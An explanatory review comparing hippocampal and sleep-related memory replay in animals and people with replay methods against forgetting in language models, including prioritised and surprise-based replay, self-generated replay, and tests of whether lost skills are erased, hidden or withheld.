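To choose replays by their usefulness, an animal would also have to know how much each one will help before performing it. Mattar and Daw say that their theory identifies the most useful memories but does not explain how the brain finds them. Simpler signals might select nearly the same memories. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* suggests that surprise could trigger replay, because a surprising outcome means that earlier estimates of reward need revision. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* describes simulated animals that choose what to replay based on the layout of the environment and their past experience of it, without calculating how much each replay would help. They learned to find their way nearly as well as simulated animals that followed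 Mattar and Daw's rule, and early in learning they often replayed the same sequences. Replay that appears to maximise future reward may therefore come from a process that does not estimate that reward.

### Replay as ordinary remembering

Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro (2026), in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, go further and argue that replay follows the general principles of memory and does not calculate future reward. Their model links each experience to a context, a fading record of what came just before it. New and rewarding experiences form stronger links. During rest, one experience becomes active and brings back its context, which tends to activate experiences from around the same time. One of these then becomes active and updates the context, and the sequence continues until it ends by chance or reaches something unrelated to the task.

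While an animal is awake, its surroundings influence where replay starts, so replay tends to begin near the animal's current location. During sleep, the starting point is much more random. In this model, replay favours rewarding places because the animal stored them more strongly. In the gain-and-need theory, it favours them because replaying them would improve later choices.

A model like this can replay well-learned experiences most often, which strengthens them further and crowds out the rest. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues added a mechanism that makes replay less likely to start with items from a task as the task becomes more familiar. This helps the model match the decline in replay with familiarity, but only because they built the decline in. They argue that the brain must have some such mechanism, and point to evidence that inhibitory neurons in the hippocampus, which the model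 does not represent, become more active with experience.

Two findings favour this account over Mattar and Daw's theory of gain and need. Animals sometimes replay routes that have nothing to do with their current goal, and learning does not reduce backward replay more than forward replay, although Mattar and Daw's theory predicts that it should. Zhou and colleagues' model also reproduced a wide range of other findings with a single set of parameters. But they aimed to match general patterns rather than exact measurements, so the comparison isn't a precise test of either theory.

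The disagreement affects which memories replay is likely to preserve. If gain and need guide replay, the brain should replay a valuable memory even if the original experience was brief. If context guides replay, the brain could neglect a valuable memory because the original experience was unremarkable or has few links to others.

### Tagging memories while awake

The rewards and surroundings that made an experience important are absent during sleep, so some lasting trace of the experience must influence which memories the brain replays. Researchers call this trace a tag, and awake replay is one process that might create it.

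Yang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Selection of experience for memory by hippocampal sharp wave ripples*, looked for tags in mice that alternated between the two arms of a figure-8 maze for water. Each lap was nearly the same, but the activity of hundreds of neurons drifted steadily over the session, so the team could tell from the firing pattern roughly which lap a mouse was replaying. When the mice stopped to drink after a lap, ripples sometimes replayed that lap. In later sleep, the mice mostly replayed the same laps they had replayed most while awake. The correlation between awake and sleep replay was 0.86, and awake replay predicted sleep replay better than any other measure the team tried.

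The maze and the reward stayed the same from lap to lap, so they can't easily explain why some laps were replayed more than others. But another factor, such as the animal's alertness on a particular lap, could have increased both awake and sleep replay. To show that awake replay creates the tag, researchers would have to add or remove awake replay of particular laps and see whether sleep replay changed.

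Huelin Gorriz and colleagues suggest how a tag might work. Awake replay may coincide with signals such as dopamine, which could make the cortical neurons that represent an experience easier to activate. During sleep, those neurons would then have more influence over what the hippocampus replays. This effect might fade as replay continues, so that other memories could be replayed. Replay did slowly decline during sleep in their rats, but the researchers did not test the rest of this explanation.

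Denis, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Theta oscillations tag episodic memories for sleep-dependent consolidation*, looked for a similar tag in people. Thirty-one young adults learned 160 pairs of words and objects, then either napped or stayed awake for two hours. They did the opposite on another visit. Their recall fell by 12% after the nap and by 20% after staying awake. The team recorded participants' theta oscillations, brain rhythms of about three to eight cycles a second, during learning. On the nap visit, theta activity was stronger for pairs people later remembered than for those they forgot. On the visit when they stayed awake, there was no significant difference.

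People with a stronger theta response also had more sleep spindles (short bursts of faster activity) that coincided with the slow waves of deep sleep. People with more of these paired events remembered more after the nap. But the theta response itself did not predict how much people remembered (correlation −0.03). The results therefore support each step in the proposed path from theta to paired sleep rhythms to better memory, but not the path as a whole. Denis and colleagues found a possible mark of what sleep will preserve, but they did not measure replay, so they have no evidence that the mark works through it. In the rats, the number of theta sequences also did not predict the effect of familiarity.

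### Does replay make memories last?

Most evidence that replay causes retention comes from experiments on ripples, because researchers can detect a ripple as it starts and interrupt it with a brief electrical pulse. In rodents, interrupting ripples during sleep after training disrupts replay and markedly impairs spatial memory, according to the review *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation*. Interrupting ripples while rats are awake slows their learning of a task that requires alternating between places, and prolonging the ripples speeds learning.

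*Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations* (Deceuninck and Kloosterman, 2024) reports no such effect in three other memory tasks. In the first, rats visited four arms of an eight-arm maze and then had to find food in the other four. The arms changed on every trial, so the rats had to rely on a memory about a minute old. They made no errors on 68% of trials when a stimulation pulse interrupted their ripples, compared with 72% without stimulation. To control for other effects of the stimulation, the team also delivered the pulse too late to interrupt the ripple, and the rats made no errors on 73% of those trials.

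In the second task, the same four arms contained food for a whole session of 25 trials, so a perfect score was four visits per trial. Over the last ten trials, the rats needed an average of 4.42 visits to collect all the food with interrupted ripples and 4.43 without stimulation. The third task also showed no difference.

Deceuninck and Kloosterman conclude that awake ripples are not necessary for remembering locations over seconds or minutes, and suggest that the ripples' effects build up over longer periods. This would explain why earlier experiments, in which rats learned a fixed rule over several days, found an effect. But Deceuninck and Kloosterman trained their rats in the general rules before interrupting any ripples, and did not test memory over longer periods, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. They also used only a few rats in each task, so they could have missed a small effect.

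Ripples are also an imperfect stand-in for replay. Widloski and Foster searched for replay in three rats using only the decoded path, without requiring a ripple or a burst of firing. About 20% of the replays that occurred while the rats were consuming rewards had neither. These replays were shorter than the others but followed smooth paths through the arena at a similar speed. An experiment that detects and interrupts ripples would not interrupt these replays, so rats might still benefit from them even if the experiment found no effect.

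When replays did include ripples, the ripples clustered at particular places along the replayed paths, and those places changed when the team moved barriers in the arena. Widloski and Foster propose that ripples mark the replays worth passing on to the rest of the brain. If so, interrupting a ripple might prevent the neocortex from receiving a memory without stopping the hippocampus from replaying it.

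Recordings from inside the human brain also suggest that ripples matter. In one study, people with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted before surgery learned pictures, then napped or rested. According to *Electrophysiological signatures of memory reactivation in humans*, the overall amount of reactivation did not predict which pictures they remembered. But the original study, *Electrophysiological mechanisms of human memory consolidation*, reports that replay was stronger around ripples than just before or after them during light and deep non-dreaming sleep, though not while the patients were awake.

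Interrupting every ripple changes how much the brain replays, but doesn't show whether replaying one memory instead of another changes which of them lasts. Researchers can test this with sounds. If an animal has learned to associate a sound with one route, playing the sound during sleep makes the animal more likely to replay that route, as Huelin Gorriz and colleagues point out. Schapiro and colleagues cite a study in which similar cues, given while people were awake, helped their weaker memories more. Such experiments come closest to testing the effect of selection, because they change what the brain replays, not just how much.

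### When recalling one memory weakens another

Practising some memories can also harm related ones. This effect, called retrieval-induced forgetting, involves deliberate recall rather than spontaneous hippocampal replay. In the standard experiment, people study words in categories, such as *animal–tiger*, *animal–chicken* and *furniture–couch*. They then practise recalling half the words in half the categories, for example by completing *animal–t…*. On a later test, they remember *tiger* better than before, but they remember *chicken* worse than *couch*, although they practised neither. *Couch* is the baseline because they practised no words from the furniture category.

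Rereading the practised words, unlike recalling them, usually doesn't make people forget related words. Racsmány and Keresztes (2015), in *Initial retrieval shields against retrieval-induced forgetting*, had one group recall selected words and another reread them. Both groups remembered the practised words better, but only the recall group forgot related words. This contrast is not clear-cut, because a direct test of whether practice affected the two groups differently narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.058). Earlier studies found the same contrast, with some exceptions.

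There are three main explanations:

- **Inhibition.** Trying to recall *tiger* also brings *chicken* to mind, and the brain suppresses the competitor. Reading *tiger* creates no competition, so there is nothing to suppress.
- **Interference.** Practice strengthens *tiger*, which then gets in the way when someone tries to recall *chicken*. In its simplest form, this explanation predicts that reading should do as much harm as recall.
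- **Change of context.** Recalling some of the words puts people in a different frame of mind from the one in which they studied. On the final test, they search their memory as they did during practice, which favours the practised words.

In further experiments, people first tried to recall the whole list and then practised only part of it. The practice still helped the selected words but no longer harmed the others. Racsmány and Keresztes predicted this from the context explanation, because people had already gone through every word in the new frame of mind during the first recall. The inhibition explanation also fits the result, since it makes no firm prediction about the effect of an initial recall.

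Sleep can reverse the harm. Liu and Ranganath (2021), in *Resurrected memories*, taught students to associate each of 96 scenes with two words, then had them practise recalling one of the words for some of the scenes. The two words were either related or unrelated in meaning, and the students studied them either one after the other or in different lists. In the largest of three experiments, 200 students took the test 12 hours later, after either a day awake or a night's sleep. The table compares recall of the unpractised word with recall of words from scenes where the students had practised neither.

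| The two words | After a day awake | After sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Related, studied together | +23 points | +18 points |
| Related, studied far apart | −5 points | +6 points |
| Unrelated, studied together | +5 points | +6 points |
| Unrelated, studied far apart | −7 points | −14 points |

Practicing one word helped students remember the other whenever they had studied the two together. When they had studied the words far apart, practicing one harmed their memory of the other, but after sleep it helped if the words were related. An earlier experiment found the same change from harm to benefit between a test after 10 minutes and one after 24 hours. The 12-hour experiments suggest that sleep mattered, not just the passage of time, although the two groups also studied and took the test at different times of day.

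For unrelated words studied far apart, selective practice did more harm after sleep than after a day awake, because sleep went with much better recall of the comparison words (44%, against 34% after a day awake). Recall of the unpractised words was no worse after sleep, at 30% against 27%. Selective practice seems to have kept these words from gaining the same advantage as the comparison words.

Liu, Ranganath and O'Reilly built a computer model to explain the reversal. When people are awake, what comes to mind depends partly on when they learned it, so recalling one word seldom brings back a related word from another list. The researchers assumed that this influence weakens during sleep. In the model, replaying a practised word can then activate a related word learned at another time, and the hippocampus and neocortex strengthen the connection between the two words. Unrelated words have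 no such connection and don't benefit.

Liu and colleagues also assumed in their model that sleep favours recently practised memories, whereas Schapiro and colleagues found more replay of weak memories during waking rest. Liu and colleagues based their assumption on the reversal that the model was meant to explain, so the model's success in explaining it can't confirm the assumption. The experiments tested the students' recall but did not record their brain activity, so nobody knows which words they replayed.

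## Does it matter which examples a language model replays?

A model usually forgets a little less when its developer chooses the replay examples by a rule instead of at random, but the gain is often only a point or two of accuracy. Covering all the old tasks and categories seems to matter more. In one set of experiments, giving every old task an equal share of the replay buffer helped more than choosing the best examples within each task, and a rule that probably left out whole categories did much worse than random choice. Most studies report averages over many tasks, so it is hard to tell from them how any particular skill fared.

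### Random buffers and rare skills

A developer can apply a selection rule when filling the buffer, when drawing examples from it during training, or both. Reservoir sampling is the standard way to fill it at random. A buffer with room for 500 examples keeps the first 500 that arrive, then stores the *n*th example with probability 500/*n*, replacing one chosen at random. Every example seen so far has the same chance of being in the buffer, so it tends to hold many examples of common skills and few or none of rare ones.

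Suppose a skill appears in 0.1% of the old data. The chance that a random buffer of 500 examples contains none of it is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. If the old data includes 20 skills this rare, the buffer will miss 12 of them on average. A second developer who draws another 500 examples from the same data will miss a different set of about 12, though neither developer chose to drop any skill. The buffer would need about 3,000 examples to have a 95% chance of including even one example of a given skill.

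Drawing fresh examples throughout training makes it unlikely that the skill will be left out entirely. Over 10,000 draws, the chance of never seeing it is about 1 in 22,000, although it still makes up only 0.1% of the replayed examples. A developer who can label the skills in advance can also set aside some of the replayed examples for each one.

These figures give the chance that replay omits a skill, not the chance that the model forgets it, since some unrehearsed skills survive anyway.

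### Prioritised experience replay

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, developed a way to rehearse some memories more often than others in programs that learn to play Atari games. Each memory records one step of play: the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. The program estimates the future reward, *V*, from each situation, and a step is surprising if it reveals a large error in that estimate:

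*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *r* is the reward, *s* and *s*′ are the situations before and after the action, and *γ* reduces the weight of later rewards.

Always replaying the step with the largest error works badly. The program updates a step's recorded error only when it replays that step, so a step that starts with a small error may never come up again. Random rewards can also cause large errors that teach the program nothing, and repeated training on a few steps leads to overfitting. Schaul and colleagues therefore drew steps at random, with probabilities that depend on their priorities:

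*P*(*i*) = *p*ᵢ^*α* / Σₖ *p*ₖ^*α*

In one version, the priority *p*ᵢ is the size of the error plus a small constant, which gives every memory some chance of replay. The exponent *α* controls how much the priorities matter. For three memories with priorities of 9, 4 and 1, the probabilities are 64%, 29% and 7% when *α* is 1, and 50%, 33% and 17% when it is 0.5. When *α* is 0, all three are equally likely.

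Frequent replay gives some memories more influence than their share of experience warrants. To correct for this, the method multiplies each update by a weight:

*w*ᵢ = [1 / (*N* *P*(*i*))]^*β*

where *N* is the number of stored memories. When *β* is 1, a memory that comes up twice as often has half as much influence each time, so on average all memories count equally. Schaul and colleagues raised *β* to 1 over the course of training. Their aim was to learn faster from the same experience, and the full correction works against any lasting preference for particular memories.

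Prioritised replay outperformed uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games. Those scores measure how well a program learned one game, so they are not evidence about which old skills survive new training. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts prioritised replay to language models.

### Rehearsing what the next update would damage

A large error on an old example doesn't mean that new training will make it worse. Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019), in *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, chose examples by the damage they were about to suffer. For each batch of new examples, the method takes four steps:

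1. Calculate the weights the model would have after training on the new batch alone.
2. Draw 50 stored examples at random.
3. Measure the loss on each of them with the current weights and with the trial weights.
4. Discard the trial weights, then train on the new batch together with the 10 stored examples whose loss would rise most.

For a small update, these are the examples whose gradients conflict most strongly with the new batch's gradient. The method doesn't replay examples on which the update would improve the model's performance or leave it unchanged.

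Aljundi and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers that learned a few categories at a time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the method raised final accuracy from 41.3% to 47.6% when the buffer held 100 images per category. With 20 images per category, there were fewer examples to choose from, and accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 29.8% while forgetting barely changed. In a longer sequence of 20 tasks, the method reduced forgetting from 23.5% to 18.0%, but accuracy rose by only half a percentage point.

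### Predicting what a language model will forget

Language models can forget examples that seem unrelated to the new training. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) corrected a FLAN-T5 model's answer to a question about research methods. The model then wrongly judged that two questions about losing weight quickly were not duplicates.

Before the correction, the model slightly favoured "duplicates" over "not" for the weight-loss questions, with raw scores of −2.23 and −2.30. The correction lowered the scores of these words by 3.78 and 3.38 in the research question, where neither was a plausible answer. This did not affect the answer to that question, but part of the change carried over to the weight-loss questions. There, "duplicates" fell by 0.40 and "not" by 0.26, which put "not" ahead.

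Jin and Ren corrected many of a language model's errors one at a time and recorded which old answers became wrong, using 100 examples from each of 36 earlier tasks. They then trained a separate model to predict which old examples a new correction would make the language model forget. This model turns each example into a list of numbers, takes the dot product of the lists for the old and new examples, and adjusts the result for how often the old example is forgotten overall. Replaying the examples it predicted would be forgotten caused less forgetting than replaying random ones. A more interpretable predictor, which estimated how much the score changes on the corrected example would carry over to old examples, worked for BART models but failed for T5 models.

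*Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) predicts forgetting in much the same way as one might predict film ratings. It uses a table with a row for each new task, a column for each old example, and the amount of forgetting in each cell. If a few underlying patterns explain most of the table, an algorithm can fill in the missing cells from the known ones. These predictions were more accurate than those based on text similarity, and the study used them to give examples the model was likely to forget more weight in replay.

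### Storing the most surprising examples

Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *SuRe*, used surprise to decide what to store. They measured the surprise of a sequence of *T* tokens as the model's average loss per token:

*s* = −(1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*(*z*ₜ | earlier tokens)

Before training on a new task, the method scores every sequence in the task's dataset and stores the most surprising ones in a buffer. The buffer holds 2% of all the data, split equally among the tasks. During later tasks, training draws examples from the buffer at random.

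The team trained T5-Large, a language model with fewer than a billion weights, on two sequences of tasks. One had four text-classification datasets, and the other had 15 datasets that also covered reading comprehension and logical inference. The table shows average accuracy on all tasks after training.

| Training | 4 tasks | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One task after another, no replay | 39.3% | 4.2% |
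| Random replay (reservoir sampling) | 76.9% | 69.1% |
| Surprise-based replay | 77.2% | 72.1% |
| All tasks together | 80.0% | 76.3% |

On the longer sequence, random replay added 65 points and surprise-based selection added another three. Averaging the weights over the course of training helped about as much as selection, raising the score for random replay to 72.5%. Selection and averaging together reached 75.1%.

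On the four-task sequence, surprise-based replay reduced forgetting from 3.9 points to 1.0, but final accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. Hazard and colleagues calculate forgetting by subtracting final accuracy from an average-performance score, and that score also fell, from 80.8% to 78.2%. Much of the reduction in forgetting therefore came from the lower average score rather than from higher final accuracy.

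The methods in the table also differ in both how they choose examples and how they divide the buffer among tasks. Surprise-based replay gives every task an equal share, while reservoir sampling does not. To separate these effects, the team built a random buffer with equal shares, filled at the end of each task. The next table compares it with the other two methods on the 15-task sequence, using a version of surprise-based replay that also fills the buffer at the end of each task.

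| Buffer size | Random, reservoir | Random, equal shares | Most surprising, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 69.8% | 71.5% | 71.4% |
| 300 | 70.6% | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| 500 | 69.1% | 72.4% | 73.1% |
| 1,500 | 70.7% | 73.0% | 74.6% |

Equal shares and later storage together added 2.3 points on average, and choosing surprising examples added another 0.7. The team also varied the amount of replay and found that choosing surprising examples helped more when there was less replay. Its advantage over a random buffer with equal shares was 0.9 points with one replayed example for every two new ones, and 1.7 points with one for every 16.

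A variation on the rule did far worse than random replay. When the team measured surprise only on an example's label, such as "sports" for a news story, accuracy fell to 64.9% on four tasks and 61.2% on 15. Hazard and colleagues think the buffer filled with examples from a few surprising categories and left others out. This is some of the best evidence for the strong claim about replay, because the buffer's contents changed but its size did not. But the team did not report whether the model forgot the categories that were missing from the buffer.

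In preliminary tests with Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was much larger. Accuracy on the 15-task sequence rose from 50.5% with ordinary replay to 68.5% with surprise-based replay. These tests used only one task order for each sequence. They also did not include a random buffer with equal shares for each task, so much of the gain may come from balance between tasks.

### Where random replay does as well

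Two earlier comparisons, which Hazard and colleagues cite, found little benefit in selecting examples by surprise. Isele and Cosgun tried several storage rules in reinforcement learning, and reservoir sampling worked best. Araujo and colleagues repeated the comparison with language models, and surprise-based selection again did poorly. Hazard and colleagues' version may have done better because it uses known task boundaries to keep the buffer balanced.

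The advantage of replaying surprising examples also disappeared when Hazard and colleagues trained a model on running text from five subjects in turn. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Subject | Random replay | Surprise-based replay |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.7 | 13.8 |
| Chemistry | 21.4 | 20.3 |
| Physical science | 15.8 | 17.5 |
| Mathematics | 13.9 | 13.6 |
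| Philosophy | 14.5 | 13.4 |
| Average | 15.7 | 15.7 |

The averages are nearly equal, but random replay did better in biology and physical science, and surprise-based replay did better in the other three subjects. If these differences are real, the choice of examples changed which knowledge survived but not how much. The team gave no error ranges, so the differences could be due to chance.

Random and self-generated text also protected the average loss well in the experiments described earlier. For a developer who cares about average performance, a large random sample is a strong choice that takes little compute. By contrast, Aljundi and colleagues' rule measures the loss on every candidate example twice for each new batch, and surprise-based storage needs an extra pass through each dataset.

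### Training with and without replay data in CapTrack

Thede and colleagues used CapTrack to test how including general data affects a finished model when it trains on legal text. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 8 to 14 billion weights on legal examples alone or on a mix of legal and general examples. They used instruction tuning, DPO or both in sequence, and kept the total amount of training the same.

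The mixed effect of the general data, noted earlier, varied with the model and the training method. Where forgetting increased, it particularly affected default behaviour and how reliably models followed instructions.

A related comparison kept the amount of training data fixed and changed its source, from the legal mixture to Tulu 3, a public collection of general instructions and preferences. Averaged over models and methods, the general data had these effects:

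- Forgetting increased slightly in mathematics and reasoning, but models coped better with reworded questions.
- Models became worse at refusing unsafe requests and made more claims that went beyond the reference answer, but they left out fewer of its key points.
- Models followed instructions slightly less well but kept more reliably to a required output format.

The content of the training data therefore affected which capabilities declined, even with the amount held constant. But switching to Tulu 3 replaced both the new and the old material, so it doesn't isolate the effect of replay.

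The "replay" data in the first comparison also consisted of general examples that Thede and colleagues had collected, whereas strict replay would use the data that originally trained Qwen, Llama or Gemma. Training on the collected examples could teach a model new habits of style and refusal, much as training on substitute pretraining text made Llama forget more in the Verilog experiment. The mixed results are a reason to be careful about calling any general dataset replay, and they don't show how well the original data would have worked.

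### Does self-generated replay miss rare skills?

If a model has accurately learned the proportions of its training text, a skill that made up 0.1% of that text should make up about 0.1% of the model's samples. Self-generated replay would then include about as few examples of rare skills as a random buffer of the old data.

The way developers sample can make it worse. They often use a "temperature" below 1, which makes likely text likelier and unlikely text rarer. At temperature *τ*, the probability of each option becomes

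*p*ᵢ′ = *p*ᵢ^(1/*τ*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*τ*)

Suppose a model writes 0.1% of its documents in Basque and the rest in English, and that a single choice at the start determines the language. At a temperature of 0.7, the share of Basque falls to about 0.005%. A set of 500 documents would then contain no Basque about 97% of the time, compared with 61% at a temperature of 1. Some developers also exclude unlikely tokens, which could remove Basque from the samples completely.

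Repeated rounds could compound the loss. If the first replay set contains no Basque and the model's Basque weakens, the model may be even less likely to write any when the developer collects the next set.

The self-generated replay experiments described earlier don't show whether this happens in practice, because none of them tracked rare skills separately. Image models offer some evidence that generated replay can distort old material. The generator that Aljundi and colleagues trained on handwritten digits produced blurred and fading digits. When they searched for generated digits on which the new training was about to worsen performance, instead of sampling at random, accuracy on one test rose from 79.3% to 82.1%. Their generator was small and was learning from a stream of data, so a large language model might reproduce old material much more faithfully.

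A direct test would add examples of different skills to the pretraining data at known rates, such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Researchers could then count how often each skill appears in the model's samples and measure how well it survives fine-tuning when those samples are replayed.

### Google's sleep framework

*The sleep framework*, an October 2026 post from Google Research, proposes periods of "sleep" in which a language model stops taking in new data and trains on text it writes itself. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-stage method.

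The first stage, memory consolidation, uses a network in which some blocks of weights update often and others rarely. Before an update overwrites a fast block, the method adds a small set of new weights to the next, slower block. The old version of the model then writes text, and training adjusts only the new weights so that the updated model's predictions match the old model's. In one test, a model learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other; neither language was in its pretraining. With three consolidation stages, it did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately.

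The second stage, "dreaming", selects among self-generated examples:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several texts based on it. At each layer that divides its work among specialised subnetworks, it also uses a randomly chosen one, which mixes in unrelated knowledge.
2. The method scores each text by the gradient that training on it would produce. It keeps the highest-scoring texts and adds a few random ones for variety.
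3. A separate copy of the model trains on each text that remains. If the copy does better on a test task, the text earns a reward of 1, and otherwise 0.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write texts that earn rewards.

Behrouz and colleagues tested the full method by asking a model questions about passages it had trained on but could no longer see. They then removed one part of the method at a time.

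| Version | Accuracy after 1 passage | Accuracy after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Full method | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Without selection by gradient | 47.1% | 45.2% |
| Without random subnetworks | 48.0% | 44.7% |
| Without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Dreaming added 10 to 13 points, while choosing dreams by their gradients accounted for one or two. Similarly, in the surprise experiments, replay itself mattered far more than the choice of examples. But the question test measured how well the model learned new facts, not what it forgot. The reward in the dreaming stage depends on the task being tested, so it doesn't directly reward preserving skills that the task doesn't use. Consolidation covers more of the old model's behaviour, but only what appears in the text that the old model generates.

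### How far the comparison with the brain goes

The benefit of interleaving old and new material carries over best to language models, where it greatly reduces forgetting. This agrees with the theory of complementary learning systems, but the agreement is not fully independent evidence because the theory drew on the failures of early neural networks.

The priority given to weak or surprising memories carries over only partly from people to language models. People more often replayed the satellites they remembered worst, and storing high-loss text gave language models a small advantage in most of Hazard and colleagues' comparisons. But text can have high loss either because the model has learned it poorly or because it is unpredictable, like a serial number or a wrong label. InfoRS, an earlier method that Hazard and colleagues describe, tries to separate these cases by discarding surprising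 examples that the model still predicts badly after an update.

Other details match less well. If replaying a memory lowers its priority, as one proposal about the brain suggests, recalculating surprise after each replay should also help a network. In Hazard and colleagues' tests, recalculating lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 74.7% on four tasks and from 72.1% to 71.4% on 15 tasks. The selection rules also have no counterpart to "need" in Mattar and Daw's theory. They measure error or expected damage, so they don't favor a skill that users need every day over one that nobody will use.

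Practising some material can make people forget related material they did not practise, and something similar could happen in neural networks. Aljundi and colleagues found that the old digits most at risk from new training looked like the new ones but belonged to other classes. Learning to recognise 9s can make a network misread 4s and 7s, so replaying 9s but not 4s might also make it misread 4s. The cause may be different from the cause in people, because the digits interfere through shared weights and not through recall. To test for this effect in a language model, researchers could replay half the facts about one topic, then compare how well the model remembers the other half with how well it remembers facts about a topic they did not replay.

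The brain and a language model also store old experience differently. The hippocampus is a network whose memories change and fade, and it can replay only what it has retained. A replay buffer is separate from the model and keeps exact copies of old examples for as long as the developer wants. The sleep framework is closer to the brain here because its fast and slow blocks are both parts of one network.

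Coverage is also a much larger problem for a developer than it was in the replay experiments, where the rats ran on two tracks in each session and the volunteers studied 15 satellites. A language model's pretraining data runs to trillions of tokens, most of which the developer will never replay.

In animals, experience, reward and familiarity influence replay through processes researchers are still trying to identify. A language model's developer sets the replay priorities, sometimes unintentionally, by choosing a dataset, buffer size or sampling temperature. Unlike a neuroscientist, the developer can read the whole buffer before training starts and add whatever is missing.

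## Is a capability that was not rehearsed erased or only hard to reach?

When further training makes a language model stop answering a question correctly, the knowledge behind the answer often survives, at least for a while. Researchers have recovered lost facts and skills by rewording the prompt, by retraining on other old examples, and sometimes by continuing the same training. But stored knowledge also decays, though more slowly than behaviour changes. A small model with no spare capacity has to overwrite something to learn anything new.

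### Overwritten, hidden or withheld

Suppose a model that could translate French stops doing so after long fine-tuning on English customer-service conversations. The training may have overwritten the weights the skill depended on. The skill may instead be hidden, meaning the weights still support it but ordinary prompts no longer bring it out. Or the training may have taught the model to give another response, such as a refusal, to requests it could still fulfil.

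These possibilities predict different results:

| Test | Overwritten | Hidden | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the prompt or add worked examples | The skill stays lost | It often returns | It returns if the prompt avoids the trained refusal |
| Examine internal activity | No more information than in a model that never had the skill | More information | More information |
| Retrain briefly | As slow as learning afresh | Faster | Faster, perhaps almost immediate |

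The last two tests need a comparison model that never had the skill, because retraining can teach a model the skill from scratch, and the classifiers that researchers use to examine internal activity can learn it themselves.

All three tests detect overwriting better than they distinguish a hidden skill from a withheld one. The best sign of withholding is that the failures follow a rule. For example, a model that refuses to translate French but correctly answers English questions about a letter written in French can probably still understand French.

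Poor recall alone doesn't show whether a capability was erased or is only hard to reach. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning can expose private data, calls information "hidden" when direct questions seldom recover it, and notes that this implies neither deletion nor intact storage.

### Changing the prompt

In 2023 Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan proposed that a model first infers which task a prompt calls for, and that fine-tuning skews this inference towards the tasks in the new data. Harmon and colleagues summarise this work as concluding that fine-tuning shifts task inference rather than erasing capabilities.

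Fine-tuning could make a model seem to have forgotten how to translate French even if its French is unchanged. Suppose a French sentence in a prompt could be something to translate or something to reply to, and the model starts with equal prior probabilities for the two tasks. If the prompt fits translation four times better than it fits a reply, the odds are 4 to 1, and the model translates 80% of the time. Suppose fine-tuning on conversations then makes the prior probability of a reply 19 times that of translation. The odds become 4 to 19, and the model translates only 17% of the time. A clearer prompt that fits translation 100 times better than it fits a reply would raise this to 84%.

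Later work on larger models has found cases of this kind. Harmon and colleagues noticed that programming models sometimes answered a question such as who was president of the United States and then continued into code, which made the answer hard to extract. Worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. Similarly, in the InstructGPT results described earlier, supervised fine-tuning lowered the DROP score only when the prompt had no worked examples.

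Rewording can also bring back facts that researchers deliberately changed. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites work that recovered supposedly deleted facts through rephrased questions or from the model's internal activity. It also cites a study of ROME and MEMIT, two methods for rewriting individual facts in a model's weights. In that study, masking fewer than 10% of the edited weights reversed more than 70% of the edits. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) suggests that some of the false answers models give after fine-tuning may likewise come from degraded recall rather than lost knowledge.

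If a model gives a fact correctly when prompted in a new way, that is strong evidence that the fact survived fine-tuning, provided the prompt doesn't contain the answer. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the fact was erased, because nobody can try every prompt.

### Looking inside the network

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used models small enough to examine closely. In one experiment, they trained a model to count how often certain letters, mostly *a*, appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings in which *b* always or usually appeared exactly once more than *a*. The model could therefore get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one.

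Fine-tuning the model to count *b*'s seems to have hidden its ability to count *a*'s, largely without erasing it. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, the model no longer reported the number of *a*'s, but removing 5 to 15 neurons restored this ability and damaged the new one. Jain and colleagues called the small added change a "wrapper" around the old skill. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as its input, and it could still recover the number of *a*'s. The probe did worse only when fine-tuning used a higher learning rate and the model had seldom counted *b*'s in pretraining.

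*Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026) found a similar gap between internal activity and answers in Llama-3.2-1B. The paper describes a method for learning to classify text in stages without replay. Disrupting the method's protective mechanism at the start of the fourth stage lowered the model's accuracy on earlier classes by 80 to 82 points. A newly trained probe could still separate those classes nearly as well as before, but a probe from the undisturbed model could not, so the information had survived in a form that the old readout no longer matched.

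The output layer accounted for only part of the lost accuracy. In a run that protected the body of the network but not its output layer, accuracy ended at 23.8. Replacing the output layer with the one from a fully protected run raised accuracy to 61.8, still well below that run's 80.4.

Probes can make retention look more complete than it is. Separating a few classes requires much less information than writing a correct answer, and a probe may pick up information that the rest of the network never uses.

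### Measuring how quickly a skill returns

Hermann Ebbinghaus found in the 1880s that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, an effect psychologists call savings. Hetherington and Seidenberg's networks, described earlier, showed the same effect. An experiment has to compare the speed of relearning with that of first-time learning to show that the old memory is responsible.

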